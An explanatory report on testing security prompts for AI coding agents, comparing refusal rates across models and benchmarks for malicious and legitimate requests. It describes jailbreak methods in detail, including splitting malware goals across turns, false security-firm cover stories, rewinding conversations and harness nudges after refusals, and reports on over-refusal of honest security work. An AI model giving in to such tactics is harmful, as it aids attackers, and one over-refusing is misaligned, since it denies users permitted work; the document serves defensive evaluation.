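Because Anthropic tested the two defences together, the February figures don't show how much each contributed. Measuring each one's effect would have required two more conditions, one with only the system prompt and one with only the reminder.

In later tests, the reminder gave no additional benefit for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a page in an independent online wiki about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The system prompt therefore probably accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Opus 4.6. In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the reminder no longer had a measurable security benefit for any model in Claude Code, and it removed the reminder.

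Removing the reminder makes sense, since it uses tokens on every file read. But it could only have an effect when the agent read a file, and an agent can write malware from scratch without reading any. The result may not hold for an attacker who supplies an existing malicious program and asks the agent to improve it, unless the test set contained enough such requests.

### Later models

Anthropic has continued to publish this test, with 61 malicious requests instead of 49. Since the Opus 4.8 card, it has run the test only with the Claude Code system prompt. The table gives each model's first score and, in brackets, the latest score Anthropic published for it in a later document. All dates are in 2026.

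| Model | First score | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 96.72% (June: 96.21%) | 92.75% (June: 89.16%) |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 95.08% (July: 89.42%) | 92.12% (July: 99.82%) |
| Mythos 5 | June | 90.25% (September: 90.7%) | 99.64% (September: 99.0%) |
| Sonnet 5 | June | 92.37% (September: 90.7%) | 91.55% (September: 96.9%) |
| Opus 5 | July | 89.00% (September: 83.6%) | 99.82% (September: 99.7%) |
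| Mythos 5.1 | September | 90.3% (October: 88.5%) | 98.4% |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | 84.3% | 98.9% |

The first Mythos Preview figures come from the wiki's page on *Claude Code*. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, and Mythos 5.1 is the same as Fable 5.1, but the Fable versions are for general use and have additional safeguards that can block a request or pass it to an older model. The coding test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 leaves out these safeguards to measure the model's own behaviour. Fable 5 therefore has more protection in actual use than the figures suggest.

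The first scores don't reliably show that newer models refuse fewer malicious requests, although they seem to when read from top to bottom. Some of the scores in brackets differ from the first scores by more than the models differ from each other.

Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest case. It refused 80.94% of malicious requests in April, 89.34% in May and 76.60% in June. The model was the same throughout, and Anthropic describes the June requests as unchanged from May. By June, however, Anthropic had replaced the AI model that graded the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5, with Sonnet 4.6, and warned that results might look "slightly different". The change of grader is the most likely cause of the drop of nearly 13 points from May to June, though unreported changes may also have contributed.

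Even rows in the same published table may not be comparable. In the early June card, the Mythos Preview figures match those from May to two decimal places, but the figures for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 have changed. Anthropic probably copied the Mythos Preview figures from the earlier card without regrading the transcripts. An operator who changes the grader partway through a series of tests should regrade the old transcripts, or at least a sample of them, before comparing old and new results.

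### Over-refusal in Sonnet 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 calls the results of the coding test "more mixed". Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, up from 76.60% for Sonnet 4.6, but completed only 91.55% of legitimate ones, down from 97.33%. One would expect this pattern from a more cautious model.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who uses the agent. Suppose a company's agent receives 10,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are malicious. At these rates, switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would stop about 16 more malicious requests and refuse about 570 more honest ones. A company might accept this if each malicious request could cause serious damage, but its security staff would notice the extra refusals.

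The trade-off looks quite different with other published scores. In the May card, Sonnet 4.6 refused 89.34% of malicious requests and completed 92.88% of legitimate ones, which would make it almost indistinguishable from Sonnet 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave Sonnet 5 a success rate of 96.9% on legitimate requests. That was still the lowest of the four models there, so Sonnet 5 probably over-refuses somewhat more than the others, though by less than Anthropic first reported.

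The September figures also suggest that a model can refuse most malicious requests and still complete nearly all legitimate ones. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both refused 90.7% of malicious requests, but Mythos 5 completed 99.0% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 completed slightly more, 99.7%, but refused only 83.6% of the malicious requests.

### Do better-trained models need the prompt less?

The February test gives some support to the idea that a security prompt adds less when training has already taught a model to refuse most malicious requests. Of the four models tested, Sonnet 4.5 refused least without the defences and Opus 4.6 refused most. The defences raised their refusal rates by 32 and 16 points respectively. Even for Opus 4.6 the benefit was large, since it failed to refuse about one malicious run in six without the defences and almost none with them.

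The question is open for newer models because Anthropic no longer publishes results without the system prompt. The reminder became redundant, but that may be because the system prompt already included similar instructions.

Training has clearly improved the small models. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its safety tests, that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5 in the same test. It also completed 98.9% of legitimate requests, up from 88.7%. The larger models show no such trend in refusals. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 refused at about the same rate, 89.00% and 89.42%. In October, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% and Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2%, but with 61 requests, these rates are too close to Haiku 5.5's to rank the three models. The larger models have become more willing to do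 legitimate security work, which most of them now complete almost every time.

The October result for Haiku 4.5 is puzzling because the same model refused 96.73% of malicious requests in February with both defences. Anthropic says the October tests measure the model on its own unless noted, so the system prompt may have been off. If so, the prompt would have made little difference to Mythos 5.1, which refused 88.5% in October and, with the prompt on, 90.3% in September. But Anthropic used similar wording in earlier cards for tests with the prompt on. It seems more likely that the prompt was also on in October, and that Haiku 4.5 did worse because the requests and grading had become harder. Running the October test again without the prompt would settle the question.

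At a refusal rate of 81%, the agent still did not refuse in about 116 of 610 malicious runs. The release of a newer model is therefore not enough reason for an operator to drop a security prompt. Anthropic removed the file reminder only after finding that it had no measurable benefit, and it is reasonable to apply the same standard to the prompt itself.

### A test that almost every model passes

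The Opus 4.6 card also includes an older test, which Anthropic had used since the first Claude 4 models. The models received 150 malicious coding requests, with coding tools but without additional safeguards. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused all of them, Opus 4.6 refused all but one, and Sonnet 4.5 refused all but two.

Anthropic calls this test saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. The test also can't measure how well a security prompt works, because even the best possible prompt could prevent only two failures with Sonnet 4.5 and none with Haiku 4.5. The single-turn failure rate of 2.60% in the Google study leaves similarly little room to tell a good prompt from a better one.

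The high scores are also a poor guide to how a model treats other malicious requests. Without the added defences, Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7% of the older set and 63.06% of the 49 requests for Claude Code. This difference of more than 35 points between the two sets of requests is larger than any difference between models in either test.

Even so, an operator has good reason to keep a saturated test. Anthropic uses the 150 requests to detect sudden regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. If an agent that normally refuses all 150 suddenly accepts 15, something has gone wrong, perhaps in the model, the harness or a recent edit to the prompt. The test is small enough to repeat after every such change. It is less useful for detecting small declines, since a true refusal rate of 98% would produce about three failures, close to the two Sonnet 4.5 had on an ordinary run. If a model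 refuses all 150, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

Evaluators can measure progress again only by adding requests that current agents sometimes accept. The newer Claude Code test had also nearly reached its ceiling by February, when Opus 4.6 refused 99.59% of malicious requests with both defences. For the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic added tasks that involved creating ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to *Section 8*, earlier models failed on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 refused only 83.31% of the malicious set.

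## Testing whole conversations with and without the prompt

An evaluator has to run whole conversations to see how an agent would treat the employee who extends an ordinary backup utility message by message, because testing single requests cannot show this. Each test case is a scenario with a harmful goal and an attacker who pursues it over several messages. The evaluator runs every scenario with and without the security prompt.

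### The Google study

Roshan and Nagesh ran a test of this kind on a coding assistant made up of several cooperating sub-agents. In the protected version, every sub-agent received about 500 tokens of security guidelines, while the unprotected version had none. Both versions faced more than 150 single-turn attacks and 32 multi-turn attacks.

| Attacks | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt | Reduction in percentage points | Relative reduction |
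|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 19.48% | 2.60% | 16.9 | 87% |
| Multi-turn | 75.00% (24 of 32) | 46.88% (15 of 32) | 28.1 | 37.5% |

The single-turn percentages fit a total of 154 attacks, with 30 failures without the prompt and 4 with it. The relative reduction, meaning the share of the original failures that the prompt removed, was far larger for single messages (26 of 30) than for conversations (9 of 24). The reduction in percentage points was larger for conversations, because the unprotected agent failed at a much higher rate there and had more room to improve. To judge whether the protected agent is safe enough, an operator needs the rate of remaining failures, which was about one in 38 for single-turn attacks and almost one in two for multi-turn attacks.

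Attackers also needed more chat turns and "significantly more adversarial effort" to get past the protected agent, and they switched to disguised requests when open ones failed. The extra turns help defenders because each message gives a monitoring system another chance to detect the attack. The size of this benefit is unclear because Roshan and Nagesh's published abstract gives no figures for it.

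The abstract also does not identify the model, the wording of the security prompt, the turn limit, the rule for counting a failure, or whether the attackers were people or programs. It gives no results for honest requests, so the protected agent may have refused more requests of every kind. The study is good evidence that a prompt can stop nearly all single-message attacks and still leave an agent open to manipulation over several turns, but it is weak evidence about the rate another operator should expect, especially since each of the 32 scenarios shifts the multi-turn rate by about 3 percentage points.

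It is also unclear whether the single-turn and multi-turn attacks had the same goals. If the multi-turn goals were less obviously harmful, part of the gap between 2.60% and 46.88% would come from the goals rather than the number of messages. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing each goal in both forms. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) does this with seven models, giving each agent a harmful task once as a whole and once as a series of harmless-looking subtasks.

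In a system with several sub-agents, one that receives only part of the conversation may have too little information to recognise an attack, regardless of its prompt. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* compares 13 ways of organising such systems and separates attacks that agents refuse during planning from those they stop during execution. The same distinction would show an operator which sub-agents' prompts are preventing attacks.

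### Few published tests use conversations

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts in May 2026. Ten contain only single-turn requests. RedCode and JAWS-Bench follow an agent through a whole run, but each run starts from one request. Only MoCHA spreads an attack over several user messages, and it tests models that reply with text instead of agents with tools. None of the thirteen therefore tests a coding agent against a multi-turn attacker, as the Google study does.

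Young and Moody also found that none of the collections reports a standard measure of how often independent graders agree on what counts as a refusal. This is a bigger problem for conversations than for single requests, because a grader may have to decide whether an agent that helped with four messages and declined the fifth has refused.

Newer tests have begun to fill the gap. In one test from *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a sandboxed command-line coding agent receives three to seven user messages of up to 600 characters each. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies multi-turn attacks in several languages to agents with tools.

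### MoCHA

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split malicious coding goals into conversations of up to five messages. The 3,601 conversations cover 13 types of malware. Each message has a label for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious.

Models rejected these conversations far less often than single-turn attacks. The rejection rate was 45 percentage points lower for GPT-4o and 54 points lower for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. About half the conversations also use persuasion, such as a false claim of authority, although Young and Moody list that combination as missing from the field. Persuasion probably doesn't explain the drop, since the single-turn attacks in the comparison use the same techniques. But some of the split requests may be milder than the originals. Zhou and colleagues did not run any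 of the resulting code, so they could not check whether the pieces combined into working malware.

They also tested a short safety prompt on nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt raised the average rejection rate only from 22% to 26%. The largest gain was 14 points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and two models rejected fewer attacks with the prompt. Further training on MoCHA's examples raised the average to 48%. These rates pool single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they do not show how much the prompt helped in conversations.

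The wording of the prompt may have limited its effect. It told the model to reject a user prompt that appeared malicious, and otherwise to be accurate and helpful. When an attack is split well across several messages, no single message appears malicious, so a model that follows this instruction literally will help with every step. A prompt meant for conversations should at least tell the agent to consider what the user's requests would achieve together. Even that might not be enough. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found in *STAC* that defence prompts gave limited protection against chains of individually harmless tool calls, and that even the best prompt became much less effective once the attacker adapted.

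### Attackers that respond

MoCHA's messages are fixed in advance, so the attacker sends the same second message whatever the model replied to the first. This makes a test cheap and easy to repeat, and both versions of an agent face the same attack. But the script stops making sense after a refusal. If the assistant declines to write the backup utility, the script still asks it to extend "the program you just wrote", which doesn't exist, while a real employee would rephrase the first request. An agent with a security prompt refuses more often, so the script breaks down more often, which tends to make the prompt look more effective than it is.

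A responsive attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. One set of tests, on covert influence campaigns, includes ten different conversations for each of 16 scenarios. A responsive attacker may take a different route each time, so a single conversation per scenario would leave much to chance.

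Anthropic also has a stronger automated attacker for testing its cybersecurity safeguards. It can send up to 400 messages, gets feedback on which ones the safeguards blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Going back removes the refusal from the history, so the model under test has no record of the earlier attempt. Many chat interfaces let users do the same by editing an earlier message. If an operator's product allows this, the test attacker should be able to do it too.

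Anthropic uses an attacking model without safety training, because a model that refused to play the attacker would make the defence look stronger than it is. An evaluator comparing two versions of an agent should use the same attacking model, attacker instructions and message limit for both, even though the conversations will differ.

### Safety instructions in a chat product

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains one of the few published comparisons of whole conversations with and without a system prompt. Anthropic tested the model on its own and then with a nearly final version of the claude.ai prompt, which includes safety instructions. Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat product, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

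| Topic | Harmless replies to single harmful or risky requests, without → with the prompt | Appropriate conversations, without → with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% → 99.98% | 84% → 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% → 100% | 60% → 94% |
| Elections | 99.67% → 100% | 90% → 88% |

A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. This is stricter than avoiding harm in one reply, and each topic has its own rubric, so scores are not directly comparable across columns or rows. Even so, the single-turn scores gave almost no indication that the model would handle 40% of the self-harm conversations badly.

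Anthropic found that the prompt had a large effect on two topics but no measurable effect on elections, where the small fall is well within the margin of error. Three other configurations show a similar pattern. With the prompt, the share of self-harm conversations handled appropriately rose from 69% to 90% for Opus 5, from 63% to 90% for Sonnet 5 and from 58% to 100% for Fable 5. Their election scores changed by at most 5 points and did not always rise.

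One likely reason is that the self-harm instructions are specific. Before the launch, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope, so Anthropic added an instruction against doing so. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but testing the new prompt on the same scenarios that revealed the fault can inflate the measured benefit. An operator can guard against this by also testing on scenarios that weren't used to write the prompt.

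The reviewers also described two ways the model failed to keep to a safety judgment over a long conversation. It sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A coding assistant could fail in the same ways. It might extend the backup utility before asking whose files it will copy, or refuse to include saved passwords and then give in when the employee claims to be authorised. Anthropic found that the claude.ai prompt only partly corrected these patterns.

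### The turn limit

The maximum number of messages in a conversation test can decide its result. Suppose an unprotected agent usually complies with the attacker at the fourth message and a protected one at the ninth. The security prompt would appear to work perfectly in a test limited to five messages but useless in one limited to ten. Since the prompt in the Google study increased the number of turns an attacker needed, the unknown turn limit could have affected the 46.88% considerably.

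It is better to report the failure rate after every message than a single rate at the end. For $n$ conversations, the share in which the attack has succeeded by message $k$ is

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T_i \le k]$$

where $T_i$ is the message at which the attack first succeeds in conversation $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. An evaluator plots this curve for both versions of the agent. If the protected agent's curve levels off well below the other, the prompt prevents some attacks altogether, at least within the limit. If it eventually catches up, the prompt only delays them.

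MoCHA limits conversations to five messages, and the multi-turn test of *Agent Hacks Agents* limits them to seven. An employee could send many more in an afternoon. If the harness shortens old history, as Codex does, some test conversations should be long enough to trigger that shortening.

The agent's work on each message needs a separate limit. *Agent Hacks Agents* allows up to 25 steps per message and ends the run after ten minutes. An evaluator should record runs that hit such a limit separately from refusals.

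### Grading the whole conversation

A grader that reads one message at a time can miss manipulation spread across several, just as an input filter that works this way can. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, the grading model receives the full record, including the messages, tool calls, tool outputs, reasoning and final answer. The test software also won't start if anyone has changed the grader's instructions. This prevents one cause of the shifting scores seen in Anthropic's coding tests, though changing the grading model could still shift them.

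The evaluator also has to decide how much help counts as a failure. *Helpful to a Fault* counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes every phase, in order, by the final turn. In its influence-campaign tests, Anthropic counts even partial help towards a harmful outcome as a failure. These rules can give opposite results for the same conversation. If the agent writes the backup utility, extends it to the whole department and then refuses to include saved passwords, the attack is unsuccessful by the definition in *Helpful to a Fault*, but the agent may still have failed under Anthropic's rule because the employee already has most of the program.

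Neither rule is always right. A test that counts writing an ordinary backup program as a mistake would reward an agent for refusing honest users. For each scenario, the evaluator could decide in advance at which message a careful person would stop helping, much as MoCHA labels the growing suspicion. The evaluator can then report which agents stopped in time, stopped late or never stopped.

In long conversations, refusal wording doesn't reliably show whether a model withheld help. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a simulated user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined each time, but while declining it described how to make such a list.

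With an agent, the grader can check what changed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* defines checkpoints for every harmful task, which are conditions that must be true of the files or systems after a successful attack. It counts a full success only when the agent has met every checkpoint. For the password copier, a checkpoint might be that a decoy password file has arrived in a test folder. Checking these conditions catches harm that the agent never mentioned and avoids counting a program that the agent described but never built.

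### Refusals that do not last

JAWS-Bench also tries to run the code the agent writes. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in an empty workspace, one with a single unfinished malicious file, and one with a malicious project of several files with one function removed. The benchmark grades each run in four stages. A language model decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. If it is harmful, software checks the code for syntax errors, and another agent tries to run it in an isolated container.

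| Workspace | Agent complied | Result was harmful | Code had no syntax errors | Code ran to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One unfinished file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Several files | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

Each percentage is a share of all requests, averaged over models, and each stage includes only runs that passed the previous one. Checking every stage matters because agents given a single file complied more often than in the empty workspace, but far less of their code worked. In about half of these single-file runs, the agent had trouble replacing the marker where the missing code belonged. Follow-up messages from the attacker would probably raise the 4.3%.

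The automated grading seems fairly reliable. The researchers graded 100 results themselves and disagreed with the language model on three. They also checked 50 of the attempts to run code and found no errors in the grading. These checks are small, but readers need evidence like this before they can trust the failure rates from conversation tests.

JAWS-Bench also shows a problem with stopping a test at the first refusal. Saha and colleagues sent openly malicious requests to seven models, first directly and then through an agent. The average success rate rose from about 31% to 45% with the agent, a factor of 1.4. The average of the individual models' ratios was 1.6.

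The logs suggest how this happened. A model would refuse at first, and the harness would then automatically tell it to continue. While planning its next step, the model often reinterpreted the task as an educational demonstration, which it expanded into a complete program over later tool calls. Although the user had sent only one message, the harness had the same effect as a user who keeps pressing after a refusal. An operator can look for this by letting test runs continue after a refusal, and could probably reduce it by having the harness end the task when the model declines.

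GPT-4.1 was an exception: its success rate fell from 34% to 15% in the agent. It still agreed to about 35% of the requests, but often stopped to ask a question. A responsive attacker would have answered, so GPT-4.1 looked safer partly because the test had no second turn.

Saha and colleagues also tried a security prompt in the workspace with several files. It told the agent to assess the request, then inspect the files, and refuse if completing the task could cause harm. Compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4.1 had complied with 97% of the requests without the prompt, so even a 43-point drop would have left it complying with more than half. The instruction to inspect the files is still worth copying, because the project may reveal a malicious purpose even when the user's message looks ordinary.

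### Honest conversations

A conversation test, like a single-request test, should include honest users. Zhou and colleagues tested their safety prompt on standard programming exercises and found that average scores changed by less than 3 points, but those exercises look nothing like an attack.

A harder test would pair each attack with an honest conversation that begins the same way. In the honest version, an administrator could ask the agent to write the backup utility, extend it to the whole department, and then make it skip password files and notify the owners. A good agent would help with all of these requests and refuse in the malicious version only at the point where the two diverge. If it refuses both at the second message, the prompt has made it avoid the topic.

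### Attacks across several conversations

An attacker can also spread the work over several conversations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tests this by clearing the history between subtasks, so the agent cannot connect them and a security prompt that tells it to consider the whole conversation does not help.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's safeguards, used a similar approach. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They reported ten sessions in which they split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only because a less capable model supplied critical steps. Anthropic expects such models to achieve comparable results on their own. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal openly, but Anthropic's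 policy allowed each answer to the split requests, so a grader who saw only Fable 5.1's side of the work would have had little reason to record a failure.

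## Testing malicious requests that look like ordinary functions

When the security prompt in the Google study blocked openly malicious requests, attackers turned to requests disguised as ordinary functions. Roshan and Nagesh conclude that defenders should rely less on fixed filters and more on analysing what the agent is doing and what the user intends. They don't report how many attacks were disguised, so it is unclear how many of the protected agent's failures came from disguise rather than persistence.

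### Why disguise works

A program that copies saved passwords before a company replaces its laptops may be identical to one that steals them. The difference is whose passwords they are, whether the owners agreed, and what happens to the copies.

Much of the information that distinguishes a malicious request from a legitimate one is outside the conversation. An administrator's permission may be in an email that the agent never sees, and an attacker has no reason to reveal a plan. If both send the same words from the same workspace, the agent will refuse them equally often, whatever its prompt contains. A security prompt can therefore help only when the request or workspace contains a sign of the attack, such as an odd destination for copied data.

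Coding agents turn functional specifications into working programs, and a specification rarely states who may use the result. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) examined a related problem with models that act in place of network software such as a firewall. Attacks still succeeded when the models were told only what the software should do. Once the instructions included security requirements, no attack on the firewall succeeded against any of the 15 models. With DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, 12–42% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. The setting is different, but the result supports telling an agent what to refuse as well as what to do.

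Disguised requests also exploit gaps in agents' technical reasoning. *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write and run code, found that agents resisted explicit threats but often failed when recognising the danger took expertise. Attacks that described malicious code in words succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks that used the code itself. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap with their safety reminders.

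Disguising a malicious request as an ordinary function can work better within a longer task. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot gave 8 harmful responses out of 816 in direct chat, and 816 out of 816 within a longer coding task. Kumar and Maple tested Copilot at its default settings, with no added security prompt, so the result does not show how much such a prompt would have helped.

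### Cover stories in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code to spy on a wide range of companies and government bodies. According to Schneider in *Will agents hack everything?*, Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible and said the attacks succeeded "in a small number of cases". The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive testing, and split the operation into small tasks that did not reveal its purpose.

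That story is hard to disprove within a conversation, because real security testers do much the same work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that each step of such an attack can look like a routine task for a security team. The pattern appears only over time, as the steps cover more of the target, reach deeper into it and extract more data. *Re Anthropic Chinese cyber attack* points out that Anthropic could see this wider context in its usage data, but the agent working on a single subtask could not.

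Attackers may not always need such an elaborate story. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that one inexperienced attacker had breached 14 companies with the two agents. Che, Poveda and colleagues argue in *Script Kiddie Uplift* that low-skilled attackers have the most to gain from AI-assisted coding. A vague request can be hard to judge even when it contains no lie, because it gives the agent little evidence of what the user wants.

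Reported incidents show that attackers can get past the safeguards of real products, but not how often they succeed, because failed attempts rarely become public. Measuring the success rate requires a controlled test.

### The Purdue study

Xu and colleagues, at Purdue University, built such a test from about 2,200 requests that conceal their harmful purpose. The dataset is public, and Xu lists the study as part of the benchmarks for OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents. *ASTRA Safety Benchmark*, the documentation for the public version, and the paper's abstract together describe how the researchers made the requests:

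1. They divided cybersecurity into prohibited domains, such as malware, and then into families of techniques.
2. A group of language-model agents drafted requests for specific techniques, worded like a developer's ordinary questions.
3. Reviewing agents scored each draft on whether it was realistic, specific enough to act on, and plausible as an innocent request. Only drafts with high scores stayed in the dataset.
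4. Several language models checked that each request would produce something harmful without openly stating a harmful intent.

The dataset also records why each request is harmful, but the agent under test sees only the request. The researchers say the dataset covers far more of cybersecurity than earlier benchmarks and that its requests hide their intent better.

*Add security benchmark with ASTRA* (XZ-X, 2026), the code submission for the public version, explains that the requests were based on OpenHands' own security policy. The public version runs OpenHands with its standard system prompt, which probably includes that policy. If so, an agent that misses a disguised request has failed to connect it with a rule already in its prompt.

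Xu and colleagues tested nine agents in OpenHands and compared three ways of catching the requests. The first relied on the agent to refuse after reading the prompt. The second was a per-step guardrail, which assesses the risk of each action as the agent works. The third was a dry run, in which the model predicts its actions and their consequences without carrying them out.

The guardrail detected significantly more harmful requests than refusal alone, but missed a "non-trivial fraction". The dry run achieved a meaningful part of this improvement. Results varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a good average may hide a serious weakness in the area that matters most to an operator.

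The guardrail probably has an advantage because actions are more specific than requests. An employee can ask for a backup of "settings folders", but the program has to specify the folder that contains saved passwords. A dry run may reveal that folder before the agent writes anything. An operator could try adding an instruction to the security prompt to work out which files a program would read, who owns them and where the data would go. But the dry run can't establish whether the owners agreed.

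### Detection without prevention

In the public version of the test, a harmful request counts as detected if the agent labels any of its actions medium or high risk. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, explains that the agent rates its own actions because the system prompt requires it to. This guardrail is therefore closer to a prompt-level defence than to an independent runtime check. A model fooled by the disguise may rate its own actions as low risk.

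The test lets the agent continue after a warning, for up to 500 iterations by default, so detection doesn't mean that the agent stopped. The warning may also come after the agent has already written the harmful program. OpenHands can instead pause and ask for confirmation of risky actions, but this helps only if someone other than the user answers.

The scoring may also undercount detections. It counts a refusal under the model provider's usage policy as a detection, but seems to miss a refusal written as an ordinary reply, because that reply has no risk rating. Operators using the benchmark should therefore count written refusals separately.

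A larger problem is that the dataset contains only harmful requests, so an agent that labelled every action medium risk would score 100%. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If each honest action has an independent chance $q$ of a medium or high rating, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ actions is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 2\%$ and $n = 50$, this is 64%. The honest tasks used for comparison should therefore be about as long as the harmful ones.

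### One function, three purposes

The small test in *Re Anthropic Chinese cyber attack* compares malicious chains of subtasks with everyday ones. Everyday programming tasks are too unlike attacks to show how an agent would treat a legitimate request that resembles one, such as a request for an administrator's backup utility.

Matched requests keep the function the same and change only the stated purpose. For the running example, the specification could be a program that copies selected folders, including the one with saved passwords, from every computer in the department to a shared folder. The evaluator then writes three versions:

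- **Honest purpose:** the company is replacing the laptops, and their owners have agreed to the copies.
- **Harmful purpose:** the employee wants to sign in to colleagues' accounts without their knowledge.
- **No stated purpose:** the request contains only the specification.

The wording should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the harmful version uses words such as "steal" and "victim", the agent may react to those words rather than to the purpose. The evaluator should use test accounts and decoy passwords, start each run in a fresh session, and test all three versions with and without the security prompt.

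| Harmful purpose | No purpose | Honest purpose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Completed | Completed | The agent reacts to an openly harmful purpose, so an attacker only has to leave it out |
| Refused | Refused | Completed | The agent requires a justification, which an attacker can invent |
| Refused | Refused | Refused | The agent reacts to the function itself, which stops the disguise but also the administrator |
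| Refused | Completed | Refused | Something in the honest explanation, perhaps the mention of permission, triggers a refusal |
| Completed | Completed | Completed | The agent offers no protection against this function, even when the user admits the purpose |

An agent with the first pattern would get a perfect score in a test of openly malicious requests. The second pattern looks better, but the attackers in Anthropic's report had a justification ready. Requiring a justification still has some value, because it gives the company a claim to check. If an employee says that the department is replacing its laptops, the IT team can easily confirm it.

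Some responses fall between refusal and completion. If the agent asks who owns the files, the evaluator should send a prepared answer and continue the test. The agent may also write the utility but exclude the password folder. This would suit many administrators, but an attacker might be able to add the folder back by editing one line. The evaluator should record these outcomes separately.

### What the prompt changes

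Suppose that adding a security prompt raises the refusal rate from 70% to 95% for requests that state a harmful purpose, from 10% to 20% for those that state no purpose, and from 5% to 15% for those that state an honest one. In a test of openly harmful requests, the prompt would appear to prevent 25 of every 30 failures. Against an attacker who leaves out the purpose, it would prevent only 10 of every 90. The agent would also refuse 10 more of every 100 requests from honest users who state their purpose.

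It is best to compare the versions of each function before averaging. Among $n$ functions, let $b$ be the number that the agent refuses only in the harmful version and $c$ the number it refuses only in the version with no purpose. The difference between the two refusal rates and its approximate standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

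With 60 functions, one run per version, $b = 30$ and $c = 2$, the gap is 47 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. This shows that the agent depends heavily on users revealing a harmful purpose. Detecting a much smaller gap would require more functions.

A second comparison keeps the honest purpose and changes the function. One version of the backup utility notifies the owners of the files, while the other hides from them and sends the copies outside the company. An agent that refuses only the second version is checking whether the program fits its stated purpose. Rules about such details should inconvenience honest users less than a ban on copying passwords, since Fu and colleagues' policy also worked best against attacks with a distinctive pattern.

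The operator can also tell the agent more about its job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that many system prompts describe what an agent should do but don't state which tasks, tools and data are off limits. This makes it hard to tell a legitimate variation from an attempt to expand the agent's role. If a company's assistant is only for its website, the prompt can exclude department-wide backups, so the agent doesn't have to guess why someone wants one. That rule would block legitimate work if the assistant also served the IT team.

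### Permissive and strict rules

For requests with no stated purpose, the operator has to choose which mistake is worse. Let $\pi$ be the share of such requests that come from attackers, $H$ the harm from completing an attacker's request, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest one. A refusal doesn't always prevent the harm, because the attacker may get the program elsewhere, so let $u$ be the share of the harm that it does prevent. Refusing is better on average if

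$$\pi u H > (1-\pi)C$$

If complying with a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, and a refusal prevents all of that harm, refusing is better once about one request in 1,000 is malicious. If a refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to about one in 100. Nobody knows these values precisely, but different estimates of them help explain why people disagree about the rules.

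The case for permissive rules partly assumes that $u$ is low. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that safety training and guardrails may slow misuse only temporarily, because capable attackers can remove them from models they run themselves. Strict rules would then mainly hinder the defenders who follow them. Refusals can also have serious drawbacks. *PurpCode*, which presents a method for training safer coding models, calls refusing harmless questions "unacceptable in coding assistance".

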